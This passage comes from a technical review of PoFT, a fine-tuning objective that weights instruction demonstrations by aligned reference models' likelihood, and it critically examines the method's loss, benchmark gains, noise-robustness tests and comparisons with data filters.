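With a constant reference, the weight depends only on the target model and is higher for examples that model has learned less well. Noisy demonstrations are harder to learn, so they receive about twice the weight of clean ones.

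Focal loss, a method from computer vision, behaves in much the same way. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced it because easily recognised background regions dominated the gradient when training object detectors, and found that γ = 2 worked best. With that setting, the factor is 0.25 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for a probability of 0.9. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) warns that focal loss's emphasis on misclassified examples could be counterproductive on noisy data.

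On good data, a weight that falls as the model improves can help even if it doesn't measure the quality of the examples. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights each demonstration by 1 minus the model's current success rate on the prompt. The method estimates that rate by checking two of the model's answers, so the weight is 0, 0.5 or 1. The training data were 10,000 multiple-choice questions with worked solutions by a much larger model, filtered and cleaned by hand. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 57.4 per cent with these weights and 52.2 with unweighted SFT. It had scored 56.4 before fine-tuning, so most of the difference is damage from SFT that the weights avoided. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the two methods tied at 24.2.

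The method would probably do badly with wrong answers in the dataset. If the demonstration and the answer key contain the same mistake, a model that solves the problem correctly counts as failing, and the demonstration keeps its full weight until the model has learned to make the mistake.

A weight from the reference models alone has the opposite weakness. From the first step, it almost removes noisy demonstrations, but also every correct response to which the reference models assign low likelihood, even if the target model could still learn a lot from it. *PriFT* (2026) weights single tokens in a broadly similar way, using a frozen pretrained model. In its tests, a reference that followed the target model during training did no better than the frozen one, which is some evidence that an independent signal contributes more than the target model's current likelihoods.

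Wen and colleagues' result suggests that part of PoFT's advantage over SFT could come from the way its weight on an example shrinks as the model learns that example. Fan and colleagues varied the reference models and how they combined the scores, but did not test a constant score. Doing so, or shuffling the reference scores among the demonstrations, would show how much the quality signal adds.

### What the loss aims at when responses conflict

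The weight describes a single training step. When demonstrations conflict, we can also calculate the probabilities at which training would settle. The calculation below is not from Fan and colleagues' paper. It covers a simplified case with one prompt, one reference model and a fixed set of possible responses. The loss uses the probabilities of whole responses, without dividing by length, and the target model can assign any probabilities that add up to 1.

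Let qᵢ be the share of the demonstrations that contain response i, sᵢ the reference model's probability for it and pᵢ the target model's. The average loss is

Σ qᵢ log(1 + sᵢ / pᵢ).

To minimise it while keeping the sum of the pᵢ at 1, one introduces a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each response to zero:

qᵢ sᵢ / [ pᵢ (pᵢ + sᵢ) ] = λ.

This is a quadratic equation, pᵢ² + sᵢ pᵢ − qᵢ sᵢ / λ = 0, with the positive solution

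pᵢ = ( −sᵢ + √(sᵢ² + 4 qᵢ sᵢ / λ) ) / 2.

λ takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is convex in the pᵢ, so it has only one minimum. If the reference distribution equals the data distribution, then λ = 1/2 and pᵢ = (−qᵢ + 3qᵢ) / 2 = qᵢ, so the target model reproduces the data, as it would under SFT.

Suppose now that the demonstrations contain two good responses, A and B, and a bad one, C:

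| Response | Share of the data (q), also SFT's result | Reference probability (s) | PoFT's result (p) | τ at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.600 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.395 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The noise falls from 20 per cent of the data to about 5 per cent of the model's probability, for the reason shown in the last column. At the minimum, pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ times τᵢ, as if the number of copies of each demonstration had been multiplied by its final weight. B ends slightly above both its share of the data and its reference probability, so the result isn't simply a blend of the data and the reference model.

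The suppression is gradual. When s is very small, p is close to √(q s / λ), so a response that is a hundred times less probable under the reference model ends up only about ten times less probable under the target model.

The values of q and s would be the same if C were a correct proof that the reference model would almost never produce, and A and B were familiar answers with a common mistake. The target model would again give C about 5 per cent, where SFT would have given it 20, so PoFT suppresses knowledge beyond the reference model as much as it suppresses noise. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to weights based on the target model's own probability.

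Their analysis also shows that a low weight does little to correct an error. A gradient step with a weight w between 0 and 1 has the same effect on the model's output as training towards a mixture that puts w on the demonstrated token and 1 − w on the model's current prediction. Suppose the correct answer is "Canberra" but the one-token demonstration is "Sydney", to which the target model gives 0.10 and the reference model 0.025, so the weight τ is 0.2. The mixture gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.28. If the target model currently gives "Canberra" 0.60, the mixture gives it 0.48. PoFT therefore still lowers the probability of the correct answer, though less than SFT, which trains it towards zero. The reference model may well give the correct answer a high probability, but PoFT uses only the probability it gives the wrong one.

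The simplified loss is closely related to noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method that fits a model by training it to distinguish real data from samples of a known noise distribution. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2012) describes the method's objective, which has one term for the data and another for the noise samples. If the reference model supplies the noise distribution, the data term is the simplified PoFT loss with its sign changed. PoFT has no equivalent of the noise term. Adding one, with responses sampled from the reference model, would move the optimum back to p = q whatever the reference model's probabilities are. This would remove the suppression of C, which counts as a bias in estimation but is the purpose of PoFT.

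Dividing by length makes the weight much less sensitive to differences in the probability of a whole response. If the responses have 300 tokens each, a 40-fold difference between the two models' probabilities for a whole response is a difference of only 0.012 per token, and τ is 0.497. With the shares and reference probabilities in the table, C's share would fall only from 20 to 19.9 per cent. PoFT suppresses a long response only if the reference model assigns it low probability throughout. If the reference model scores C at −4.0 per token and the other two at −0.7, C's share falls to about 1 per cent.

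### One weight for a whole response

A mistake can have almost no effect on the weight of a long solution. For example, suppose a 300-token mathematical solution has one wrong step, which shows in a single token. The reference models give that token a log-probability of −8.0 and every other token −0.5, so their likelihood score is −0.525, compared with −0.5 for a solution without the mistake. If the target model has learned every token, including the wrong one, at −0.3, the weight τ is 0.444 instead of 0.450. The same formula would give the wrong token alone a weight of 0.0005.

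Later tokens can make the mistake even harder to detect. If a solution adds up some numbers incorrectly and then divides the wrong total correctly, both models will give the division a high likelihood because it follows from the text before it. *GAW-PO* (2026), which weights tokens in preference training, gives examples of this pattern. Its weights tend to be large where a rejected response first departs from the preferred behaviour and small on the text that follows naturally from that departure. Standard DPO would apply the same penalty to the correct and incorrect tokens of that response.

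The single weight can also be too low for part of a response. Suppose the first half of a demonstration is sound and the second half is scrambled, with reference scores of −0.5 and −6.0, which average −3.25. Once the target model scores the whole response at −1.0, τ is 0.10 for every token, including those in the sound half.

Whether this is a drawback depends on how much good text shares a response with the error. *Token Cleaning* (2025) gives an upper bound on a fine-tuned model's error with two parts, one that grows with the proportion of bad tokens and one that shrinks as the number of training tokens increases, so removing tokens helps only if the reduction in noise outweighs the loss of data. In the solution with one wrong step, a low weight on the whole response would suppress 299 useful tokens along with the bad one, so it is probably better that the mistake barely changes PoFT's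 weight. A separate τ for each token would avoid this tradeoff, but it requires a reference model with the same tokenizer as the target model, such as the target's own starting checkpoint if that is aligned.

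## Results on ordinary instruction datasets

PoFT scored higher than SFT in all six of the main comparisons, but the margin was large on only one of the three datasets. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, separately on UltraChat200k, OpenHermes, and the English part of a bilingual version of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. Zephyr-7B-sft-full, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-6B-Chat, a smaller chat model from the Chinese company 01.AI, were the reference models that supplied the scores in every comparison. Each baseline was the same pretrained model after SFT on the same data with the same settings.

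### Leaderboard scores

The main measure is the average on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its six benchmarks are ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to), GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). These are the scores after the last epoch, with the gain split into GSM8K and the mean of the other five benchmarks:

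| Target model | Dataset | SFT | PoFT | Gain | Gain on GSM8K | Mean gain on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraChat200k | 63.26 | 63.74 | 0.48 | 2.35 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 | 5.84 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | ShareGPT | 63.67 | 64.08 | 0.41 | 2.20 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraChat200k | 65.71 | 65.90 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenHermes | 63.06 | 65.23 | 2.17 | 3.41 | 1.91 |
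| Llama-3-8B | ShareGPT | 65.44 | 65.66 | 0.22 | 1.36 | −0.01 |

On UltraChat200k and ShareGPT, most of PoFT's gain over SFT comes from GSM8K. Excluding GSM8K, the lead is at most 0.1 points. On OpenHermes, Mistral-7B's GSM8K score rose from 37.98 to 43.82, which accounts for about three fifths of its overall gain. Llama-3-8B improved more evenly there. All six of its scores rose by 1.3 to 3.4 points, and GSM8K contributed about a quarter of the total gain.

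Fan and colleagues do not explain why GSM8K benefits most. It may be because GSM8K is the only one of the six tests on which the model must write out its answer. On the others, the test software compares the likelihoods of fixed options, so damage to a model's ability to do multi-step calculations would hardly show in the scores.

GSM8K's test set is also fairly small, at 1,319 problems. If two models each solve about 43 per cent of them and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.9 points. The true figure is probably smaller, because the same problems tend to be hard for both models. A gain of 5.84 points is well beyond 1.9, but Llama-3-8B's gain of 0.91 on UltraChat200k is below it and amounts to 12 problems.

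The consistency of PoFT's gains is better evidence of an advantage than the size of most of them. PoFT was ahead on 30 of the 36 individual scores and behind on five. It also won all six overall comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if the two objectives were equally good. PoFT therefore probably has a small advantage on all three datasets, though on two of them it is too small to matter much in practice.

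PoFT's larger gains on OpenHermes partly make up for weak SFT results, since both models had their lowest SFT scores on this dataset. With PoFT, Mistral-7B reached 63.52 on OpenHermes, slightly below its SFT score of 63.67 on ShareGPT. Llama-3-8B reached 65.23, below its SFT scores on both other datasets. Using SFT on ShareGPT instead of OpenHermes would therefore have raised both models' scores at least as much as switching to PoFT did.

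### Early and late checkpoints

Fan and colleagues also averaged the scores over the epochs of each run. On OpenHermes, PoFT's average gain over SFT was 2.15 points for Mistral-7B and 1.11 for Llama-3-8B. For Llama-3-8B, the gain was 2.17 points at the last epoch, so it must have averaged less than 0.8 at the earlier checkpoints. Much of the final gain therefore comes from a late decline in the SFT model, as expected if PoFT mainly slows memorisation, and stopping SFT earlier would have closed much of the gap. For Mistral-7B, however, the gain averaged more than 2.3 points at the earlier checkpoints and fell to 1.58 at the end, so late memorisation cannot fully explain PoFT's advantage.

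Fan and colleagues also describe PoFT as more stable, because its scores vary less from epoch to epoch. On OpenHermes, the standard deviation fell from 1.62 to 0.50 for Mistral-7B and from 0.81 to 0.15 for Llama-3-8B. But in the other four comparisons, PoFT's standard deviation was lower once, equal once and higher twice.

### Scores from GPT-4 as a judge

The leaderboard says little about how well a model converses, so Fan and colleagues also used two benchmarks in which a version of GPT-4 judges the responses. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and the judge gives marks out of 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and the score is the percentage on which the judge prefers the model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo. They report these results for Mistral-7B only:

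| Dataset | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, PoFT | AlpacaEval 2.0, SFT | AlpacaEval 2.0, PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat200k | 6.35 | 6.52 | 3.98% | 4.10% |
| OpenHermes | 5.09 | 5.93 | 4.86% | 5.96% |
| ShareGPT | 6.63 | 6.83 | 2.44% | 2.61% |

OpenHermes again shows the largest gains. The improvement of 0.84 on MT-Bench is the most convincing, since the average over epochs rose almost as much, from 5.16 to 5.89. The AlpacaEval results are much weaker evidence. The gains on UltraChat200k and ShareGPT each amount to about one prompt out of 805. Even the 1.1-point gain on OpenHermes amounts to about nine prompts, and a win rate near 5 per cent has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points on a test of this size.

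Fan and colleagues call the overall differences on these two benchmarks fairly minor, and attribute this to what the benchmarks measure, such as helpfulness as people judge it. On two of the three datasets, the judge found almost no difference. Such small differences are a real limitation for a method meant to improve instruction-following.

### Why OpenHermes gains most

Fan and colleagues attribute this to the reference scores varying more on OpenHermes. They plotted the distribution of the average reference score for each dataset and found narrow peaks for UltraChat200k and ShareGPT but a wider, flatter curve for OpenHermes. When the reference scores are nearly the same, the example weights are too, and PoFT behaves much like SFT.

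Suppose, for example, that the target model scores every demonstration at −1.0. If the reference scores run from −1.2 to −0.8, the weight τ runs from 0.45 to 0.55, so the largest weight is only 1.2 times the smallest. If they run from −2.5 to −0.5, τ runs from 0.18 to 0.62, a ratio of 3.4. Adam largely cancels any factor common to all demonstrations, so these ratios matter more than the absolute size of the weights.

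The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because τ depends on the gap between the reference models' scores and the target model's. Suppose the reference models score two demonstrations at −0.5 and −2.5, and the target model scores them at −0.6 and −2.4. The reference scores are 2 points apart, yet the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. Widely spread reference scores produce unequal weights only where the target model's scores don't vary with them. Fan and colleagues plotted the reference scores but not τ, so their figure shows that the weights could differ more on OpenHermes, but not that they did.

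A wide spread in likelihood does not have to reflect differences in quality. OpenHermes is a collection of synthetic demonstrations for general-purpose assistants, and a short factual answer, a piece of code and an essay differ in how predictable they are even when all three are good. UltraChat200k may have a narrow spread because Zephyr-7B-sft-full was fine-tuned on it and so already assigns high likelihood to its responses, including the poorer ones.

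With only three datasets, other explanations fit equally well. SFT also did worst and varied most between epochs on OpenHermes, so any method that restrained training might have helped most there. Fan and colleagues then tested their explanation on Alpaca, Dolly (another instruction dataset), and deliberately corrupted demonstrations.

### DPO after PoFT

PoFT replaces SFT, which is often only the first stage of training, and an early advantage could disappear once preference training follows. Fan and colleagues therefore ran DPO for two epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs, starting from Mistral-7B models trained with SFT or PoFT. They also list Zephyr-7B-beta, a published model that its developers made by applying DPO to a Zephyr model after SFT. The figures in brackets are standard deviations:

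| Training | Open LLM Leaderboard | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, then DPO | 62.62 | 7.11 | 19.01% |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.18 (0.32) | 6.84 (0.25) | 25.09% (1.72) |
| PoFT, then DPO | 65.88 (0.12) | 7.04 (0.08) | 27.83% (3.06) |

PoFT kept its lead over SFT on all three measures after DPO, which is reasonable evidence that PoFT and DPO are compatible. The table gives little support for the synergy between them to which Fan and colleagues credit the 27.83 per cent win rate on AlpacaEval, the result they emphasise most. Without DPO, no Mistral-7B model in their experiments exceeded 6 per cent, so DPO added about 20 points or more whether it followed SFT or PoFT. The 2.74-point difference between the two after DPO is smaller than the standard deviation of PoFT's own result. PoFT's lead on the leaderboard, 0.70 points, is larger relative to the variation.

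Fan and colleagues also write that the combination is better on all the benchmarks, but the Zephyr model scores higher on MT-Bench, with 7.11 against 7.04. The difference is small and there is no standard deviation for Zephyr, so it seems fairest to call this a tie.

### What the design leaves open

The reported standard deviations measure variation between epochs of a single run, not between runs with different random seeds. According to the paper's text, they exclude the first epoch, which leaves two or three checkpoints from a run of three or four epochs, but the results caption refers to all epochs. Successive checkpoints share a starting point and most of their training, so they can agree closely even when a second run would give different results.

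Seed-to-seed variation can be as large as PoFT's smaller gains. *PriFT*, whose token weights come from a frozen pretrained model, ran each of its main methods with three seeds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The standard deviation of average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.36 points for SFT and between 0.21 and 1.02 for the weighted methods. The Open LLM Leaderboard probably varies less, because fine-tuning barely changes scores on several of its benchmarks, but a single run cannot establish a gain of 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues' additional runs with one reference model instead of three also beat SFT, but they share the same SFT baselines, so a baseline that scored low by chance would inflate the gain of every PoFT variant.

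Training settings matter too. Zephyr-7B-sft-full scores 58.17 on the leaderboard, while Fan and colleagues' own SFT model, also trained from Mistral-7B on UltraChat200k, scores 63.26. They attribute the improvement to adjusted hyperparameters. To their credit, they compared PoFT with this strong baseline, but the improvement is about ten times PoFT's gain of 0.48 on the same data. They varied the learning rate between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ but don't say which rate each run used. A rate that suits PoFT may be too high for SFT, particularly on OpenHermes, so tuning each objective separately would be a fairer test.

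The experiments also lack a control run with constant or shuffled reference scores, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the reference models' scores and how much from the shrinking of the weight. Wen and colleagues suggest that the shrinking alone might help, because full-strength updates on prompts the model has already mastered add noise to the gradient and slow learning on the rest. If a constant reference score produced most of the gain on OpenHermes, developers could drop the reference models.

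### Newer models and replications

Mistral-7B and both GPT-4 judges date from 2023, and Llama-3-8B from 2024. Pretrained models have since improved a great deal, and it isn't obvious whether this makes PoFT more or less useful. A stronger model may need less protection from bad demonstrations, but it also has more ability that they could damage. In *PriFT*'s experiments, SFT on 100,000 mathematics demonstrations lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, a 2025 model, from 29.9 to 23.2 per cent.

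As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated PoFT, used it as a baseline in a later paper, or tested it on newer models. Replication is feasible, since Fan and colleagues published their code and trained on eight A100 processors, a modest amount of hardware for this field.

*PriFT* is the closest later test, although it does not cite PoFT or compare against it. Its simpler variant multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the frozen model gives that token. With these weights, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 36.7 per cent on the same mathematics benchmarks, 13 points above SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 39.7 per cent with the weights and 23.5 with SFT. *PriFT* also rescales the weights in each batch to average 1, a check that Fan and colleagues did not run. The score barely changed, from 39.7 to 39.3, so a lower effective learning rate cannot explain the improvement.

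These weights stay fixed throughout training, so the gains cannot come from a weight that shrinks as the target model learns. This makes it more plausible that the reference scores also contribute to PoFT's gains. But the frozen model in *PriFT* is the target model before fine-tuning, and its probabilities measure how well a token fits what that model has already learned. *PriFT* therefore does not test whether a separately aligned model's likelihood adds information about quality. For PoFT, only Fan and colleagues' own experiments have addressed that question so far.

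## Training on noisy and low-quality demonstrations

Fan and colleagues tested PoFT with Mistral-7B by training for longer than usual on two datasets of uneven quality, Alpaca and Dolly, and by adding artificial noise to OpenHermes. In both tests, PoFT maintained its performance better than SFT as training went on, but the tests covered only some of the defects found in real demonstrations.

### Ten epochs on Alpaca and Dolly

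Fan and colleagues expected PoFT to have a larger advantage on datasets whose reference scores vary widely, and tested this on Alpaca and Dolly. They trained for ten epochs, rather than the three or four in their other runs, to give slow effects time to appear. Performance fell considerably with both PoFT and SFT in the first few epochs. The PoFT models then improved steadily, while the SFT models tended to get worse.

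Fan and colleagues attribute the early drop to the amount of noise in the two datasets. PoFT's own early drop is expected, because its weight does little to limit the effect of noise at the start of training. The later recovery is harder to interpret. Ten epochs on a dataset of Alpaca's size encourage overfitting even if every demonstration is good, and a weight that shrinks as the model learns an example will restrain overfitting on good and bad examples alike. The curves therefore show that PoFT tolerates long training better than SFT, but not that it reduces the influence of bad demonstrations in particular. They also show little benefit for a developer who would have stopped after an epoch or two.

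### Adding noise to OpenHermes

The test on OpenHermes is more informative because Fan and colleagues controlled the noise. They made 50,000 bad examples by matching prompts with randomly chosen responses and by inserting, deleting and changing characters. They mixed these into the original 240,000 demonstrations, so about 17 per cent of the new dataset was noise. They trained PoFT and SFT on both the original and the noisy dataset with the same settings.

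PoFT stayed ahead of SFT on both versions of the dataset, and the gap was wider on the noisy one. The SFT models declined over the epochs, most sharply on the noisy data, while the PoFT models remained stable. Ordinary overfitting affects both versions, so it doesn't easily explain why the noise widened the gap. A shrinking weight without a quality signal doesn't easily explain it either, because it would favour the noisy examples for much of the training. This result is probably the paper's best evidence that the reference scores themselves help. However, each condition was run only once, and Fan and colleagues give the results as curves without a table.

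The design also favours PoFT because the bad examples reuse material from OpenHermes, and the original demonstrations stayed in the dataset. A prompt with a mismatched response therefore usually appeared with its proper response too. When two responses to a prompt conflict, PoFT shifts probability towards the one that is more likely under the reference models. In a real dataset, a bad demonstration is often the only one for its prompt, and then PoFT can only slow the model's learning of it.

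The two kinds of noise should also respond differently to the weight, though Fan and colleagues did not report them separately. A scrambled response is improbable from beginning to end. A mismatched response is surprising mainly at the start, because after a few sentences its own text makes the rest predictable. Take a mismatched response of 200 tokens, and let the reference models score the first 20 tokens at −5.0 and the others at −1.0, which gives an average of −1.4. Let a well-matched response score −0.8 and a scrambled one −4.0. Once the target model has learned all three to −0.5, the example weights are as follows:

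| Response (invented scores) | Reference score | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Well matched | −0.8 | 0.43 |
| Mismatched | −1.4 | 0.29 |
| Scrambled | −4.0 | 0.03 |

The mismatched response still gets about two thirds as much weight as the good one. So it's quite possible that PoFT's resilience in this experiment came mostly from giving less weight to responses with corrupted characters, which a simple spelling check would also have found.

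### Reversing the preference on known bad examples

Because Fan and colleagues made the noise themselves, they knew which examples were bad. Their variant for this case, bi-PoFT, keeps the usual loss on ordinary demonstrations and swaps the two sides on the bad ones:

L = −log σ(r_ref − r_target).

Training now pushes the target model's score on a bad example below the reference score. Together, the two losses form the standard loss for classifying examples as good or bad, with r_target − r_ref as the classifier's output.

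On a bad example, the gradient lowers the likelihood with a weight of σ(r_target − r_ref), or 1 − τ. This weight shrinks as the target model's score falls, and is small once that score is well below the reference score. If the reference score is −4.0, the weight is 0.92 at a target score of −1.5, 0.50 at −4.0 and 0.12 at −6.0.

It would be simpler to multiply the cross-entropy loss by a negative number on bad examples, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RIFT* that this loss has no lower bound. The model can always reduce it further by pushing a probability closer to zero, and the gradient with respect to that probability grows without limit. Their method, RIFT, avoids this by using the probability instead of its logarithm for wrong responses. In bi-PoFT, the sigmoid prevents the loss from falling below zero. RIFT also provides some evidence that bad examples are worth using. Qwen2.5-Math-7B,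 trained on its own solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, averaged 48.7 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks with RIFT and 45.8 per cent when training discarded the wrong solutions. However, RIFT used a learning rate one-fifth as large, which may explain part of the difference.

Fan and colleagues trained bi-PoFT on OpenHermes plus 50,000 or 100,000 bad examples, and compared it with ordinary PoFT trained only on the original data. Bi-PoFT did worse at first, but over more epochs it was more stable than PoFT and overtook it. Its best score was higher with 100,000 bad examples than with 50,000. The comparison is fairly demanding because a developer who deleted every known bad example would be left with the original data.

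Developers seldom have such labels for real noise, but they can easily generate many mismatched and scrambled examples. Bi-PoFT may therefore be more useful for adding artificial bad examples to a decent dataset than for cleaning up a poor one. Fan and colleagues did not test whether it also helps when the dataset contains other, unlabelled errors.

### Fluent but wrong answers

Fan and colleagues did not inject well-written but wrong answers, which is the most important omission from these tests. They also left out correct responses that are thin or stiff, the most common defect experts found in Alpaca. Alpaca and Dolly may contain plenty of both, but the experiments on them can't show which defects PoFT resisted.

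Fluent errors in demonstrations can greatly reduce a model's accuracy after SFT. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, altered one equation in worked solutions to GSM8K problems and carried the error through to the final answer, leaving the text as fluent as before. They imitated six kinds of mistake that a model had made, such as using the wrong operator or dropping a step. After SFT on clean solutions, the small model OLMo-2-1B solved 43.6 per cent of problems in at least one of two attempts. This fell to an average of 13.8 per cent when every training solution contained an error.

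Correct solutions with a wrong final answer attached did the most harm. The wrong answer barely changes the likelihood score for the whole response, for the same reason that one wrong step barely changes the weight of a long solution. PoFT would probably have offered almost no protection in this experiment.

The effect of noisy demonstrations depends on what training follows SFT. Misra and colleagues then trained every model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to the original problems. Average accuracy returned to about 60 per cent whatever the share of corrupted solutions, and even the model that started worst ended only 1.8 points below the one that started from clean solutions. In another run, SFT used just eight short additions, all with wrong sums. Accuracy after reinforcement learning was 69.3 per cent, compared with 60.7 after SFT on clean solutions and 35.0 without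 any SFT. SFT seems to have taught the model mainly how to lay out an answer. These results support Lambert's view that later training can make up for noise in SFT, but only for tasks where a program can check the answers, and they come from one small model and one dataset.

Training on mismatched responses may be harder to undo than training on incorrect ones. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports that models recovered well from SFT on incorrect reasoning as long as it belonged to the right problem. When the experimenters shuffled the reasoning between problems, reinforcement learning became extremely ineffective, and on two of the tasks the models gained negligible reward before they stopped improving. Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning after SFT therefore have more reason to worry about mismatches than about wrong steps. PoFT's tests did at least include mismatches.

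The direct harm from mismatches varies widely between tasks. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that replacing 40 per cent of the answers in a reading-comprehension dataset with random answers lowered Qwen2-0.5B's F1 score from 68.0 to 49.7. The same share of unrelated sentences in a translation dataset lowered Llama-2-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a good translation, only from 52.0 to 50.4. Small differences in that study deserve little trust because some of the results look erratic. For example, Llama-2-7B scored 52.2 on reading comprehension with 30 per cent noise but 73.9 with 40 per cent.

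It is also unclear how much a small share of wrong answers harms a strong model. The sharp drop that *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports with 10 per cent incorrect data is doubtful. The paper comes partly from a company that sells training data, and its own results section describes the effect of 10 to 25 per cent as insignificant. The experiment also had no run on entirely correct data, so the comparison with the base GPT-4o cannot separate the effect of the errors from that of fine-tuning itself. The experiment does show fairly clearly that most of the damage in finance, health and law came when at least three quarters of the data were wrong.

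Noise in the prompt matters much less. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.8 on the reasoning benchmark BBH after training on clean instructions and 67.4 after training with 75 per cent of the instructions noisy.

### Removing examples instead of weighting them

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains bad examples can also delete them before training. Fan and colleagues compared PoFT with three published filters that do this.

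*From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), which divides a model's loss on a response given the instruction by its loss on the same response without the instruction. The method keeps the examples with high ratios. *#InsTag* (2023) describes a filter in which a language model tags the intentions behind each instruction, and the number of tags measures complexity. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) presents Deita, which selects examples for complexity, quality and diversity with a scorer trained using ChatGPT.

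IFD also uses likelihood. It divides the model's loss on a response given its instruction by the loss on the response alone. If these losses are 1.0 and 2.0, the ratio is 0.5, and the instruction already helps the model a great deal. Li and colleagues regard such an example as easy and prefer one with a ratio of, say, 0.8. They discard examples with a ratio above 1, where the instruction makes the response less likely, because they take this as a sign of a mismatch. In their own tests, LLaMA-7B trained on the 5 per cent of Alpaca with the highest remaining ratios averaged 52.1 on four leaderboard benchmarks, compared with 50.2 for the official Alpaca model, although its MMLU score was 5 points lower.

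Fan and colleagues used each of the three filters to remove 20 per cent of OpenHermes and then trained Mistral-7B on the rest. They also filtered by the reference score itself and kept the examples that the aligned models found most likely. These are the leaderboard averages after the last epoch:

| Filter | SFT | PoFT | Gain from PoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.94 | 63.52 | 1.58 |
| Reference score | 62.14 | 64.69 | 2.55 |
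| IFD | 64.71 | 64.95 | 0.24 |
| Instag | 64.04 | 64.27 | 0.23 |
| Deita | 64.31 | 64.49 | 0.18 |

Plain SFT after any of the three published filters raised the score by 2.1 to 2.8 points, while PoFT on the full dataset raised it by 1.6. Adding PoFT after a filter gained only about 0.2 points more. Fan and colleagues conclude that the two approaches complement each other, and PoFT did improve the score with all three filters. But a gain of 0.2 is no larger than the variation one could expect between two runs of the same method. On this evidence, filtering is the better choice for a developer with time for only one of the two.

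If a high reference score marked good data, removing the examples with low scores should have helped SFT, but in the reference score row it helped by only 0.2 points. Given what the other filters achieved, I think this suggests that the score is a poor measure of quality on OpenHermes. Fan and colleagues instead see the result as proof that the score works, since the model did slightly better on less data.

 

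PoFT gained far more than SFT from the same filter, and its lead over SFT grew from 1.58 to 2.55 points. Fan and colleagues attribute PoFT's advantage to variation in the reference scores, so the lead should have shrunk when the filter removed low scores and reduced that variation. It may have grown because the filter keeps predictable examples, which a model learns quickly and then overfits, and PoFT's falling weight restrains this overfitting. The increase may also be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run.

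Instag's success also suggests that bad responses may not have been the main problem in OpenHermes. Instag counts the intentions in the instruction and does not use the response, yet it achieved about three quarters of the gain from IFD. Much of the benefit may have come from dropping simple prompts. Fan and colleagues did not include a run with a random 20 per cent removed, which would show how much the choice of examples mattered. They also did not apply the filters to the dataset with injected noise, which would have been the natural place to compare hard and soft filtering because IFD's rule against ratios above 1 is designed for mismatched responses.

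Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* that hard selection can make a batch less diverse, and that soft weighting makes training more stable because it uses every gradient. They score each example by the target model's loss on it minus the loss when a few trusted demonstrations precede it in the prompt. PoFT's weight uses the same difference, r_ref − r_target, but with reference models instead of the target model with a better prompt. They then rescale the scores so that the weights in each batch run from 0 to 1. The lowest-scoring example in every batch therefore gets no weight, so even this soft method removes a few examples at each step.

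### Learning from failed attempts

More recent work on hard and soft filtering mostly concerns models' attempts at problems with checkable answers. Developers commonly discard failed attempts, though these may contain many sound steps.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts by another model to fix software bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, the model solved 28.5 per cent after training on all the attempts and 30.9 per cent after training on only the successful ones. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet mark the harmful steps in the failed attempts and excluded only those steps from the loss, which raised the result to 32.2 per cent.

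The marking was inaccurate. On steps the researchers had labelled by hand, Claude found only 28 per cent of the harmful ones, and 40 per cent of the steps it marked as harmful were not. When Slinko and colleagues removed the marked steps from the successful attempts as well, the result fell to 29.4 per cent. The unreliable signal therefore helped on failed attempts but hurt on successful ones. PoFT applies its own unreliable signal to every demonstration, and this result suggests PoFT might do better if it left trusted demonstrations at full weight.

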